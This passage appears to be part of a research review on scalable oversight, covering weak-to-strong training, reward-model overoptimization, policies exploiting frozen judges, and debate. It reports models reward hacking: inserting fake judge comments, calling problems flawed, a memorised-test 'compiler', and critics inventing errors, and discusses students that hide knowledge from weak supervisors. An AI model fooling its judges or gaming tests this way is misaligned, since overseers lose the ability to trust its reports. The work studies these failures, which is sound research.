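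The 97% is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so could tune their methods to the test set. In some cases they tried many random seeds and kept the best, or changed a single prediction to see whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. The best method also worked on maths and coding problems, but a second one worked only on maths. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not found the right way to get preferences from the larger model, and that the method may still be sound.

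How the methods work is more informative than their scores. One that recovered 93% of the gap searched the strong model's internal activations for a direction that gave consistent verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Such a direction can separate better answers from worse ones without indicating which group is better, so the method chose the reading that agreed with most of the weak labels. For that choice, the weak teacher only has to be right more often than wrong, since the strong model supplies most of the judgement. The method then gave more weight to examples where the direction and the teacher agreed. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also relies on the strong model, using a weak label only when it estimates that the strong model doesn't already know the answer.

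### Students with a reason to deceive

Relying on the student makes sense if the student has no reason to hide what it knows. Otherwise the method gives the most influence to the model that most needs supervision. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns, citing Yang and colleagues, that its estimate of what the student knows might not be robust.

Yang and colleagues' experiment is the only one described here that gave the student an incentive to depart from its teacher's goal. The student may have made errors in areas that only it knew because it could see how confident its teacher was in each label and so work out what the teacher didn't know. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a method that shows the student only which answer the teacher chose, and the pattern remained. A similar pattern appeared without a competing goal, but they acknowledge that this could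 simply reflect where the weak labels were wrong.

This is still far from a test of a deceptive model, because the student's competing incentive came from the same training as the teacher's labels. A harder test would start with a student that already had its own goal and could tell which answers its teacher could check. Such a student could score very well by behaving well on those answers.

Leike argues that getting models to use their full abilities would also do a lot to prevent deception. If misconduct is easier to detect than to commit, a monitor working at full ability should catch misconduct by a policy of similar size. But this assumes the monitor reports what it detects. If the monitor learned from weak labels, its trainers could confirm its honesty only on cases they could check themselves.

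### Fixed labels and live rewards

Most of these experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, the step that matters most for training policies. The teacher labels a fixed set of examples, and the student learns from them. Burns and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, and Le and colleagues used their reward models only to pick the best of four answers.

With fixed labels, a student can copy its teacher's errors but can't make them more common. Suppose a teacher wrongly prefers any answer that ends with "I have double-checked this", and this preference decides 2% of the comparisons. A student that copies the error perfectly loses two percentage points of accuracy on similar data. A policy trained on live rewards from the same teacher can learn to end every answer that way, so an error that affected 2% of the labels would affect every reward. A supervisor that succeeds with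 fixed labels may therefore still fail when a policy is optimised against it, as Wang's frozen judges did.

In *SwS*, a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved after training on new maths problems with reference answers from a teacher that was generally worse at maths. A filter had first removed the problems on which the two models consistently disagreed. Some of the remaining reference answers were wrong, but the Qwen model could not change them by writing a persuasive response. It could earn an undeserved reward only by reaching the same wrong answer as the teacher. This protection is available only for tasks with short answers that a program can compare.

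### From easy problems to hard ones

The third reason for optimism is that a supervisor may not need to judge answers to the hard tasks. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition maths problems with five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 4 and 5 as too hard for people to supervise and trained reward models only on solutions to levels 1 to 3. These models learned to mark each step right or wrong, then scored solutions to the harder problems. The researchers hoped that solutions to hard problems consist largely of steps like those used to solve easy ones.

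This worked well for choosing among finished solutions. The policy wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model's scores determined how much each one counted in a vote on the answer. This weighted vote beat a simple majority vote, and by a larger margin on harder problems. A reward model with 7 billion parameters even improved the results of a policy with 34 billion.

Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter policies against live reward models of the same size, which is closer to the question here. The best results from their first dataset were:

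| Training | Accuracy on levels 1–3 | Accuracy on levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Easy problems only, rewarded for correct final answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| All problems, with the reward model scoring steps | 45.4% | 14.9% |

The total gain was about seven of the roughly 260 hard problems. Training only on easy problems with an answer key also gained five, so the reward model and the extra hard problems added only about two. With a second dataset, training on all levels with one algorithm lowered the policy's accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 10.7%, although the same algorithm reached 16.0% when it used only easy problems.

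Sun and colleagues also used accuracy on a separate set of problems to decide which version of each policy to keep. Because that set included hard problems with known answers, this selection could hide a decline later in training. People supervising a system on problems they can't solve wouldn't have such a set. The results show that a reward model can be useful on problems harder than any it trained on, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would stay useful if a more capable policy were trained against it for a long time.

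### Critiques instead of verdicts

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, required even less of the supervisor. Their weak model read the strong model's answer and suggested a direction for revision, for example by pointing out a missing condition or incomplete reasoning, and the strong model then revised its answer. The weak model did not label answers or choose between them. It didn't need the solution, as long as its advice was not misleading.

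They first tried this without any training. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond and the instruction-following tasks in IFEval, a critic with 3.8 billion parameters advised a model with 14 billion. On problems from AIME, a maths competition, the critic had 1.7 billion parameters and the model it advised had 8 billion.

| Test | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with critique | Any of 16 attempts right, alone | Any of 16 attempts right, with critique |
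|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

With a single attempt, only the gain on IFEval is large. The AIME gain is two problems out of 60. The 16-attempt columns count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. They show that critiques helped the strong model find more correct answers, but someone would still have to recognise which answers were correct.

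It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the advice. Jin and colleagues used the correct answers to pick out especially harmful critiques, including ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and reused them. On IFEval, the strong model still scored 68.3% on a single attempt with these critiques, compared with 61.6% alone. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from having a second try, but the comparisons did not include a model that revised its answer without a critique. Bad advice was more harmful on GPQA Diamond, where the strong model, given four attempts, found a correct answer 68.2% of the time with the worst critiques and 74.8% of the time alone.

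Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to do without the critic. In each round, the model answered questions, received critiques and revised its answers. The researchers kept a critique only if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the model, without the critique, to match the word-by-word predictions it made when given the critique. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and ended close to that. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell to 39.3% four rounds later.

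This design avoids one weakness of live rewards. The policy isn't rewarded for the critic's approval, so it has no incentive to learn how to get that approval. But Jin and colleagues' filter depends on knowing which revised answers are correct, and a weak supervisor may be unable to tell. On tasks without known answers, some other method would have to choose which critiques to keep, and the policy might learn to exploit that method instead.

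## Does the capability gap or the judge's accuracy decide how far a policy exploits it?

When a policy trains on live rewards from a judge, it can learn to routinely give the kinds of wrong answers that the judge occasionally rewards. Two accounts explain how quickly and how far this goes. On the *gap account*, it depends on how capable the judge is compared with the policy, as in the Elo formula, where only the difference between two ratings counts. On the *judge account*, it depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the policy.

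If the capability gap decides how far a policy exploits its judge, a judge that works today will fail as policies improve, and developers will have to upgrade it with every new policy. A sufficiently accurate judge might stay useful for several generations of policies if exploitation depends on the judge's accuracy instead.

Researchers can't distinguish the gap account from the accuracy account in most experiments. When they replace a judge with a better one and keep the same policy, the judge becomes both more accurate and more capable relative to the policy, so both accounts predict less exploitation. Kenton and colleagues found that a policy exploited a weakened judge faster, which also fits either account. Researchers can separate the two with a *crossed design*, in which they train several policies against several judges so that some pairs have similar gaps but judges of different accuracy.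 For example, a weak policy with a mediocre judge might have the same gap as a strong policy with a good judge. The gap account predicts equal exploitation in these two pairs, while the accuracy account predicts more in the pair with the mediocre judge.

### Reward models of different sizes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made some of the earliest careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then trained policies against those smaller models. They could compute the true reward of any answer, so they could see when a policy's rising score from a smaller model stopped reflecting improvement in the true reward.

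The true reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was roughly

true reward = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the policy's distance from its starting point, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly exploitation reduces it. As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly while α hardly changed.

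The formula puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the true reward equals β × d. In a made-up example where α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the best true reward from 1.4 to 1.8. With a larger reward model, developers can train longer before they should stop, and they get a better policy. The usual penalty for drift mostly acted like stopping early and did not improve the true reward at a given distance.

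The policy's size mattered much less. With a 12-million-parameter reward model, Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which are 100 and 500 times the reward model's size. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but the distance at which true reward peaked and the difference between the reward model's score and the true reward were almost the same for both. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which is larger than one policy and smaller than the other.

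This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the capability gap decides how far a policy exploits its judge, at least if size is the measure of capability. But the comparison covered only two policy sizes, so larger gaps could still have an effect. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and a policy that could do so might not follow the same pattern.

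Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, and that smaller models trained this way relied more on simple features such as length. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true rewards and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its feedback. Their law also accounts for the amount of preference data and fits the results very closely across model sizes.

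In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2025) varied the sizes of the policy and the reward model from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing. According to Wang, they found that the reward model's size mattered most, even when it was already far larger than the policy. If a supervisor only had to match its policy, extra size should have stopped helping by then. The study is weak support on its own, since the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected it.

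### Twelve pairs of policies and judges

Wang designed the experiment with frozen judges to compare the two accounts. Wang paired the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with seven judges and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with five, on the same school-level maths problems. The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

Wang measured the capability gap as the judge's lead over the policy, which is the log-odds of the judge's starting AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's starting accuracy. (The log-odds of p is ln(p/(1 − p)).) AUC and accuracy aren't really comparable, since 0.5 means pure guessing for AUC but not for accuracy on these problems. A lead of zero therefore has no special meaning, and only differences between leads are informative. Comparing how well each model solves the problems would have been more natural, but Wang recorded solving accuracy for only two judges.

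Judges also differ in how many wrong answers they accept before training starts. To allow for this, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers, and then calculated the *fooled fraction*:

fooled fraction = (FPR − starting FPR) / (1 − starting FPR)

FPR is the false positive rate. The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. When the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the false positive rate rose from 21.8% to about 54%. It could have risen by 78 percentage points and rose by about 32, so the fooled fraction was about 41%. Against a Qwen judge of its own size, the same policy raised the rate from 55.5% to 98%. That rise is only about 10 points larger, but it covers nearly all of the 44.5 points available.

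The table lists the pairs in order of the judge's starting AUC. The fooled fractions are averages over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | Starting AUC | Judge's lead | Fooled fraction | Steps until half fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.7 | 37% | about 190 (most runs ended first) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.5 | 41% | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.4 | 82% | 26 |
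| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 2.4 | 67% | 44 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 2.3 | 85% | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 1.0 | 65% | 37 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.9 | 83% | 39 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 1.9 | 99% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.8 | 98% | 19 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.4 | 98% | 30 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.4 | 80% | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.3 | 97% | 21 |

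Policies fooled the more accurate judges less. The rank correlation between a judge's starting AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the judge's lead was only −0.30, and its interval (−0.80 to 0.34) includes zero. Neither measure clearly correlated with how soon exploitation began.

Before running the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang also chose two comparisons that would include it. In one, that judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter policy (2.4) than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy (1.5), so on the gap account it should have lasted at least as long. Its policy had half fooled it after 26 steps, compared with 90 for the other pair, about 3.5 times sooner. The 7-billion-parameter judge levelled off just below the halfway mark, which exaggerates the difference, but with the mark at 30%, the policy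 with the larger gap to its judge still got there 2.6 times sooner. The other comparison also went against the gap account.

Both comparisons change the policy and the judge at once, but four judges faced both policies, which allows a cleaner test. If the capability gap decides how far a policy exploits a judge, the larger policy should exploit all four further, because each judge's lead over it was more than a unit smaller. Three of the four did slightly or clearly better against the larger policy. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge seemed to do worse, at 41% compared with 37%, but the difference disappeared when Wang corrected for right answers that the scoring script had marked wrong.

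These results also count against AUC as a predictor of exploitation. All four judges had a lower AUC against the larger policy, yet the larger policy did not exploit them more deeply. The judge seems to matter more than the capability gap, but its starting AUC captures only part of what makes it hard to exploit.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

For any one policy, the judge's lead is the log-odds of its AUC minus a constant, so both measures rank the judges identically. Their correlations differ only because the measures place the two policies differently relative to each other. With 12 pairs, the interval for the difference between the correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so the experiment doesn't formally separate the two explanations. The result also depends heavily on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Without its two pairs, the correlation with AUC weakens to about −0.45.

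Size is a useful guide to a judge's robustness only within a model family. The larger judge did better in each of the three families, although the evidence for OLMo was borderline. Across families, judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended between 37% fooled (Qwen) and 85% fooled (OLMo). A judge's starting AUC does not always predict its robustness either. Against the larger policy, Llama 3B and Qwen3 0.6B started with almost the same AUC but ended 80% and 98% fooled.

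Wang looked for a better warning sign than AUC that developers could measure before training. The best of eight candidates looked more promising than AUC on the first eight pairs. But when Wang used it to predict the fooled fraction for three new judges, it was off by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 9.5 for AUC. AUC also ranked the three judges correctly, though a random guess would do that one time in six.

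A bigger limitation is that most of these judges were larger than their policies, whereas the main worry about oversight is weaker supervisors. Only Qwen3 0.6B was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The policy fooled it no sooner than it fooled the judge of the policy's own size, at least by the 30% mark, and to about the same extent. But the same-size judge was already 97% fooled, so there was almost no room for a difference, and Wang had stated in advance that this pair could not settle the question. The study therefore has little bearing on a judge that can't follow the policy's reasoning at all.

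### More acceptance without more accuracy

The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it, but no pair's average accuracy on held-out problems ever rose more than about 4 percentage points above its starting level. Accuracy fell sharply with the weakest judges. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% against the smallest Qwen2.5 judge and to 2% against the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, and by then both judges accepted nearly all its answers.

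The judges caused the larger policy's lack of progress, since it gained about five points (interval 1.3 to 9.6) when Wang rewarded correct answers instead. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points that way (interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its lack of progress is not evidence against the judges. Its collapse is evidence against them, because it still scored 32% after training that rewarded correct answers.

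A developer who watched only accuracy on the training problems could easily have missed this, because that accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, in some cases by more than 20 points. The policy samples its answers with some randomness during training, but always takes the most likely next word on the held-out test. In the four pairs with rising accuracy that Wang checked, training had mostly made the random samples more like the policy's most likely answers, without making those answers detectably better. The same thing happened early in training with true rewards, so it isn't a sign of exploitation, but it can hide exploitation by making the reward appear to work.

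The answers that fooled the judges contained ordinary mistakes rather than special tricks, so a filter for strange-looking text would not have helped. In a sample of 220, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. They were usually shorter than the wrong answers that the judges rejected, so the policies were not simply padding them.

### When the policy judges itself

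In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts, so policy and judge started as the same model. If only the capability gap mattered, a judge as capable as its policy should be hard to exploit. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered the same kind of maths problems, judged its own answers without a reference answer, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou made it answer in a short format with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 21% and left many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

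The judge was exploited even without a capability gap, since the model was judging its own answers. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of them, up from 72%, while its accuracy was still about 20%. Acceptance did not become inflated when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead.

A larger judge didn't help either when the policy grew with it. Zhou used each starting model as a frozen judge and measured how often it accepted wrong answers before and after the policy's first round of training. The rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% at 8 billion and from 60% to 89% at 14 billion. By Wang's formula, the fooled fractions are about 69%, 88% and 73%. If the judge's accuracy decided the outcome, the biggest judge should have done clearly better. The results partly fit the view that the capability gap decides it, since pairs with equal gaps had roughly similar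 outcomes. They could also mean that all three models were poor judges of this kind of answer.

Zhou then gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to judges that had played no part in its training. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 77% of those it gave afterwards. A Llama and a Gemma judge also accepted more wrong answers after training. Requiring approval from all three judges helped little because their mistakes overlapped. The share of wrong answers that passed all three still rose from 44% to 55% in the most favourable of three runs. When Zhou used this unanimous verdict as the training reward, the share rose from 41% to 73%.

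Wang found less overlap between judges' errors. Answers that fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and answers that fooled the two larger Qwen2.5 judges only partly fooled it. Errors probably transfer better when the original judge is stronger, because other judges may easily catch the mistakes that a weak judge misses.

### Can a stronger policy be easier to supervise?

Zhou's results also suggest that a more capable policy may do less damage. The amount by which acceptance exceeds accuracy is

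acceptance − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (share of right answers rejected)

The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy, because the judge can't accept more wrong answers than the policy gives. When the 4-billion-parameter model could reason step by step, its accuracy started at about 84%, and acceptance ended only 9 percentage points above accuracy, compared with 74 in the short format.

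*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend among coding agents. The supervisor was a fixed set of tests, and the 30 tasks ranged from a small data parser to a whole operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features, such as sorting or joining tables in a database. Hidden tests combined these features, as real users would. The researchers measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

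Nearly every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, did better on the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps between the two, though even the best had some gap. This seems to contradict the common view that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory to explain why it gets worse.

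Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reward hacking. An agent that tries honestly but can't make its features work together will pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, just as a cheating agent would. Zhao and colleagues did find blatant cheating, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. But their measure doesn't separate cheating from incompetence, which should be more common in weaker models. The agents also used test results only to revise their code, and the researchers didn't train them against the tests. A stronger model might exploit the supervisor more if reinforcement learning rewarded it for doing so.

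Task difficulty also matters. In the worst cases (the 90th percentile), the gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably reduce the gap. Developers tend to give stronger models harder work, so a more capable policy could be harder to supervise in practice even if it is easier to supervise on any given task.

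### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model that is hard to exploit can still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that, for faster training, its scores must also differ enough across the answers the policy actually gives, a property called *reward variance*. Suppose a policy usually gives one of three answers, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, from worst to best. The ranking is correct, but each update barely favours the best answer. A second reward model that scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 ranks the best two in the wrong order, but moves the policy away from the worst answer much faster.

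The paper proves that the minimum training time needed for a given improvement grows in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The proof assumes idealised training with exact updates, so the paper also reports tests on real models.

In one experiment, a policy with 2.8 billion parameters was trained against several reward models. A high-quality reward model supplied the true rewards. One of the models used for training ranked answers perfectly but was deliberately given low variance. The others ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. After the first pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The perfectly accurate model with low variance produced a smaller gain than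 less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes, training against one imperfect reward model even raised the true reward more than training against the true reward itself.

This advantage may not last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models, and could fall as the policy began to exploit their errors. Accuracy therefore matters most in long training, when exploitation is also most dangerous. The algorithm Wang used should make low variance matter less, because it rescales the scores for each problem to a standard spread. But when the scores are nearly equal, rescaling also magnifies any noise in them.

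The capability gap and the reward model's general accuracy don't fully explain why the best reward model differed from one policy to another. A reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's usual answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so the best choice also depends on how well the reward model matches the policy. Developers can improve the match by training the reward model on what the policy writes. In *LM as RM*, language models trained this way gave better rewards than models prompted to judge, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

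### Making the judge answer first

How developers use a judge can matter as much as how capable it is. In Zhou's experiments, the 4-billion-parameter judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, but it tended to accept a policy's answer when shown one. Even when told to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure, the judge accepted 72% of wrong answers. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing, that rate fell to 1.2% on the same 128 problems.

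If the judge really reaches its answer independently, a wrong answer can pass only if the judge makes exactly the same mistake, so the false positive rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate on those problems. Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the stricter version prevented exploitation without teaching the policy anything new.

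The capability gap matters again when the judge has to solve the problem itself. Zhou let judges choose among 16 programs for each coding problem and compared their approval of the chosen programs with the share that worked. Making an 8-billion-parameter judge write its own solution first cut the excess approval from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the excess rose from 59 to 64 points. On problems with a single short answer, a judge that can't find the answer will also reject correct answers from the policy. Such a judge needs information it can check without solving the whole problem.

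## Using the stronger model to help the weaker judge

A judge that can't solve a problem may still recognise a mistake when someone points it out. The policy is often best placed to point out its own mistakes, but it has no incentive to do so if it is rewarded for approval. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue in front of a less capable judge and each gains when the judge sees the other's mistakes.

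Debate could help a weaker judge because the judge only has to check objections, which may be much easier than finding them. A stronger policy will write more convincing wrong answers, but it should also be better at criticising them. If both abilities grow together, developers could keep the same judge while the policy improves. Jin and colleagues tested the reverse arrangement, in which a weak critic advised a stronger model.

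### How debate trains a policy

In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, the same model plays both sides:

1. As the solver, the model reads a maths problem, reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. As the critic, it reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private again and writes a short critique.
3. The frozen judge reads all of this except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
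4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

For each problem, the algorithm picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it and continues the debate from each version to the end. It then uses the rewards to update the model in that turn's role.

The solver's and critic's rewards always sum to 1, so each can gain only at the other's expense. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for answer a after critique c, an ideal critic chooses the critique that makes J(a, c) as low as possible. The solver then does best by choosing the answer that scores highest after its most damaging critique.

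Debate works only if critiques lower the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones. Suppose a judge on its own gives a correct solution 0.8 and a slick but wrong one 0.9, so training favours the wrong one. If a critic points out the error and the judge can confirm it, the wrong solution's score drops to 0.3. The correct solution has no real error to find, so its score drops only to 0.7, and training now favours it. But if an aggressive, baseless critique can push either score down to 0.1, both solutions get the same reward and training favours neither.

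After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver's answers improve. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the best case available whatever the facts.

### Earlier tests, mostly without training

Most early experiments tested only whether reading a debate helped a judge reach the right verdict. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but the comparison favored debate because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read an article that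 the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks it helped a little or not at all.

Results were more encouraging when the consultant could choose which answer to defend. Without an opponent, the judge believed the consultant about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right, so training on those verdicts would reinforce the consultant's mistakes. With an opponent arguing back, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

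*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further and trained the debaters. According to Kenton and colleagues, the debaters argued about reading questions with two possible answers, and the researchers told them which answer to defend. This design can show that training makes debates more informative, but not whether debate makes a policy's own answers more accurate, because the policy doesn't choose its answers.

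### Debate against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2026 on problems similar to those in the AIME competition. They compared it with training on the judge's verdicts alone and with training on the true answers. The policy soon became better than the judge at solving the problems.

To track the judge, they used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth: 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. With TP and FP for the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN for the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, the formula is

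MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

In the earlier example of a judge whose false positive rate rises from 20% to 90%, the coefficient falls from 0.59 to −0.13. It also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, an error that the false positive rate doesn't measure.

Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily during training. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy learned to use authoritative language, to call problems flawed and to insert comments written as if by the judge. These fake comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

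With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not start using the other tricks. Its peak accuracy was two percentage points higher than with the judge alone, which closed 45% of the gap to training on true answers.

The 45% figure is rough because the result for true answers comes from a single training run. If another run had peaked one point higher or lower, debate would have recovered 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

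Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, and they are probably right. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that is safe to run past that peak. However, some of the stability may come from slower training. They cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that changes more slowly will take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Slower training less easily explains the higher peak or why the impersonation didn't appear.

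They also found a reason to expect exploitation to spread easily. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, the policy trained on true answers did much worse on new problems, while the policy trained on the judge's verdicts lost much less of its reward. They attribute this to a judge having the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one. A trick the policy discovers on a few problems could therefore work on all of them.

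### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The policy exploited this judge faster than the original one, but debate also helped more. The judge's verdicts stayed more accurate with a critique than without one. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped further, although it had not helped the original judge. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the original judge and a critique alone.

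This is some of the best evidence that help from the policy can make up for a weaker judge. But the debate was poor. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters, and the judge was easy to sway. The solver replied with more capitals and with accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when it saw the reply. Kenton and colleagues can't fully explain this.

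### Instructions to mislead

In another test, they told the solver to give wrong final answers. Its accuracy started much lower, and at first its output sometimes revealed the instruction, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as without the instruction. Accuracy recovered even when they used the weakened judge and also told the critic to mislead that judge, although the judge's verdicts were worse and the critic continued to invent errors.

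The solver also learned to ignore the instruction when it trained on the judge's verdicts alone, so the test is limited evidence about debate. Debate's advantage was again that the judge stayed reliable for longer. An instruction in a prompt is also a mild form of misalignment, because the model had no goal of its own to protect and solving the problem correctly was the easier way to earn reward. Kenton and colleagues leave it to future work to test models that learn misaligned behaviour in training.

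### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate gives the policy a second way to exploit the judge, because the critic also earns reward by persuading it. The judge was biased towards long arguments, so in preliminary experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every debate and caused the solver's accuracy to collapse. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. They think that without some such restriction, the policy will exploit the judge by default.

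The critic has an advantage because it responds after the solver and can fit its argument to the solution, while the solver has to write something that will survive any critique. This makes the training conservative, which is partly intended, since a solution should have to withstand strong objections. But a word limit stops the critic from explaining subtle errors, which are the ones a weak judge most needs help with. For example, 150 words may be enough to explain a slip in algebra but far too few to explain a flaw in the design of an experiment.

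Instructing the critic to be honest did not help. The usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and to raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often did this, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack, because its reward was highest when the judge rejected the solution. It pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped, but also raised minor objections to wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

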